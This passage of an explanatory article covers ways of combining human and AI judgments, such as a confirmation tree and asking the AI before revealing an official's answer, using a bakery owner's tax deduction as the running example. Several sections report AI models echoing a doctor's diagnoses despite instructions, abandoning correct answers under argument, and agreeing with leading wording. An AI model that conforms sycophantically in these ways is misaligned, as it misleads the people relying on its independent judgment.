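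Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tree's decisions by pairing answers that people had given without AI, rather than having people use the tree live. They then compared the accuracy of those decisions with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

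The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. In four of the ten, the range of uncertainty for the gain included zero. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from that extra person rather than from keeping the answers separate, since people who got AI advice decided alone.

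The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, the second person chose its answer 71% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice switched to it only 34% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, with the second person rejecting the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

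### When ordinary advice does better

To explain these results, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. The signal here is correct AI advice. The hit rate is RAIR, or how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer, and the false alarm rate is 1 minus RSR, or how often they give up a correct answer for wrong advice. If people never change their minds after the AI agrees with them, then:

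accuracy with advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − h) × a × hit rate

Someone who is right 70% of the time would be right only about 75% of the time with advice from an 80% accurate AI, using the rates from the ten datasets (34% and 20%) and the same illustrative accuracies.

The theory separates two possible reasons for a poor result:

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

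bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Discrimination is 0 for someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and a positive bias means a tendency to reject advice. Rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63. People were poor at telling when the AI was right and rejected its advice too often.

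Ordinary advice can beat the tree if people are good at telling when the AI is right, or if the AI is much more accurate than they are and they accept nearly everything it recommends. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer is right as often as the AI. If people are right 70% of the time, always accepting its answer beats the tree once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 84%. With a 90% accurate AI, for example, the tree would be right 87% of the time, because a less accurate person settles every disagreement.

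This happened in a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Berger and colleagues also tested 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or other information. The tree was more accurate than 11 of them and less accurate than three, all on the hotel reviews. The largest of those three gaps was 6 points, with a version that told people how accurate the AI was.

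Following the AI alone may be better still. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the tree on six datasets. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone beat the tree in all six. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians working with an AI did not always do better than the AI alone. But the tree works without any record of past accuracy, and the bakery owner doesn't know how often her chatbot is right about kitchens like hers. If she knew it was right about 95% of them, she would do best to follow it even when the official disagreed.

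### Mistakes that pass the check

The tree accepts any mistake that the first official and the AI share, because it stops as soon as they agree. With independent errors and the accuracies above, they agree on a wrong answer for 6% of questions. If the AI has a 50% chance of repeating the official's answer, that rises to 18%, and the tree's accuracy falls from 83% to about 76%. The tree would also seem to work more smoothly, because the second official would be needed on only 19% of questions instead of 38%.

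The second person may also share the first person's mistakes. In five of the six datasets in the companion paper, Berger and colleagues found that people's answers were more like each other's than like the AI's. Two IRS phone officials could give especially similar answers, since the agency built its online tool to make their answers consistent, so an accountant might be a better choice for the bakery owner.

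The second person's skill also matters. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The tree beat ordinary AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill, when the second person came from the top third, but was 1 to 3.3 points worse when the second person came from the bottom third. An expensive expert is therefore most useful for settling disagreements.

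The tree also requires a yes or a no, and "that should generally be fine" is neither. The bakery owner could treat this hedged answer as a disagreement and ask a second person, even though the chatbot said yes. Nobody has tested this cautious extension of the method.

### Splitting an AI's advice into parts

Another idea is to have an AI judge different kinds of evidence separately and show users whether its conclusions match. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car from its photographs alone, its specifications alone, and both together. Everyone saw the assessment based on both, and half also saw the other two.

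| Partial verdicts | Followed correct overall advice | Rejected wrong overall advice |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Matched, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Differed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Differed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People did not make better decisions when they saw that the partial verdicts differed. When they saw that the partial verdicts matched, they followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Average accuracy was about 2 points higher when people were shown the partial verdicts, but the difference was not statistically significant, and all the groups remained less accurate than the AI.

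People had no reason to treat a difference as a warning, because nobody told them what it meant and they never learned the right answers. In a system where differences do predict mistakes, explaining this clearly might help. The researchers also suggest showing partial verdicts only when they differ, so that a match doesn't falsely reassure people. The bakery owner could ask her chatbot to judge the deduction once from the statute and once from IRS guidance, but two matching answers from the same model shouldn't make her much more confident.

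### Asking the AI before mentioning the official

An AI can't give a separate answer if it has already been given the human's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US doctors worked through diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start, while others first wrote down their own diagnoses and then pasted them in with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view.

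The AI seems not to have followed this instruction. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, its supposedly independent list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The bakery owner should leave the official's answer out of her first question, because telling the chatbot to ignore it may not be enough. She should also start a new chat, as the doctors did for each case.

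Neither group in the trial kept the two answers separate, because either the doctor saw the AI's answer first or the AI was given the doctor's. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start averaged 85% and those who answered first averaged 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups scored higher than doctors without AI, who averaged 75%, but the AI alone averaged 87%. The bakery owner can keep the two answers separate, since her official answered without the chatbot and she can ask the chatbot without mentioning the official.

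Withholding the official's answer can deprive the AI of useful information. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to 21 versions of eight AI models. Adding an expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while adding misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4. Some of the improvement came from copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. For models that readily conform, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's own assessment before entering the doctor's.

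The bakery owner can save the chatbot's first answer, then tell it what the official said and ask whether that changes the answer. How much a changed answer means depends on the model. GPT-4o abandoned all of its wrong answers when Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also abandoned 97% of its correct answers when they argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched about 27% and 6% of the time.

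Suppose the chatbot first says no, which leaves the bakery owner 37% sure that her kitchen qualifies, and then changes to yes after hearing about the official. If it behaved like those versions of GPT-5, she could be about 72% sure:

odds = (0.14 / 0.24) × (0.27 / 0.06) ≈ 2.6

If it behaved like GPT-4o, she should stay at about 38%, because it would have switched almost regardless of who was right.

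People can also form their own view before seeing the AI's, but this has drawbacks. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) reports that people reading medical images who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The confirmation tree avoids this second problem by requiring another opinion after every disagreement.

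### Wording the question

Even when a question leaves out the official's answer, its wording can influence the chatbot's reply. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Each decision had two reasonable options, and Parikh asked about both.

| Wording | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
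| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% |

Telling the model "I've settled on Luna" before asking the first question raised agreement by 24 points on average. Naming both options before that question lowered agreement to 31%. The questions had no correct answers and the models could reply only yes or no, so the effects might be smaller for a tax rule. Still, asking "Does this kitchen qualify, or not?" seems safer than asking "I'm planning to deduct this. Should I?"

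Sounding unsure could help or hurt. In Parikh's study, adding "maybe?" drew more agreement. But Lopez and colleagues found that opening a doctor's reasoning with a statement like "I am not confident in my reasoning" helped three models recover most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning, without removing the benefit of good reasoning. Perhaps "maybe?" prompts the model to accept a weaker claim, while an explicit statement of doubt prompts it to check the argument. If the bakery owner reports the official's answer in her second question, she should quote "generally" and say plainly that she doesn't know whether it covers her kitchen.

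### Practical steps and their costs

These findings suggest several steps for the bakery owner, though some of them rest only on reasoning.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the AI in a new chat before mentioning the official | Tested on AI models with medical cases | The first answer lacks what the official knew |
| Ask a neutral question | Tested on AI models with personal choices | Almost none |
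| Give both sources the same complete facts | Inferred | Time, and some privacy |
| Ask for the legal text and read it | Inferred | Time, and a risk of misreading |
| Ask the official what the answer rests on | Inferred | Another phone call |
| Ask a skilled second person if the answers differ | Simulated with people's answers to other kinds of questions | A professional's fee |
| Get a written answer or a ruling | Supported by law, but not tested as a way to improve decisions | Delay, and sometimes a large fee |

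Before she phones, she could write a short description of the kitchen, including who uses it and when, so that both sources get the same facts. She could then ask the official and the chatbot what other facts might change the answer. This question might bring up the family breakfasts.

When the chatbot cites a law, she should open the text herself. In the study of Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, only about half of the legal sources that models cited were correct. Recchia and colleagues found that reading further can also make people surer of a wrong answer, so she should look for exceptions that would exclude her kitchen as well as for support for the chatbot's answer. She may still misread the text, and an hour of her time may be worth more than the deduction.

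Only the tax office can explain what its official meant. She could ring back and ask which page or rule the answer came from, and which kitchens the word "generally" leaves out. If the official names the same booklet that the chatbot cited, she should count the two answers as little more than one.

If she hires an accountant to settle a disagreement, she could ask for an opinion before mentioning either earlier answer. That would keep the third answer separate too, and avoid offending an adviser who minds clients consulting an AI. She should still describe the kitchen in full.

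Whether a written answer is worth the trouble depends on what she will do with it. Suppose the deduction saves her $300 a year, and a mistake would bring a $60 penalty on top of the tax she already owed. Cutting the chance of a mistake from 10% to 5% would save her at most $3 a year on average. But if she were about to spend $30,000 on a new kitchen only because she expected to save $7,500 in tax, the same reduction would be worth about $375. That might pay for an hour or two with an accountant, but probably not for a letter ruling, which she would need before building the kitchen.
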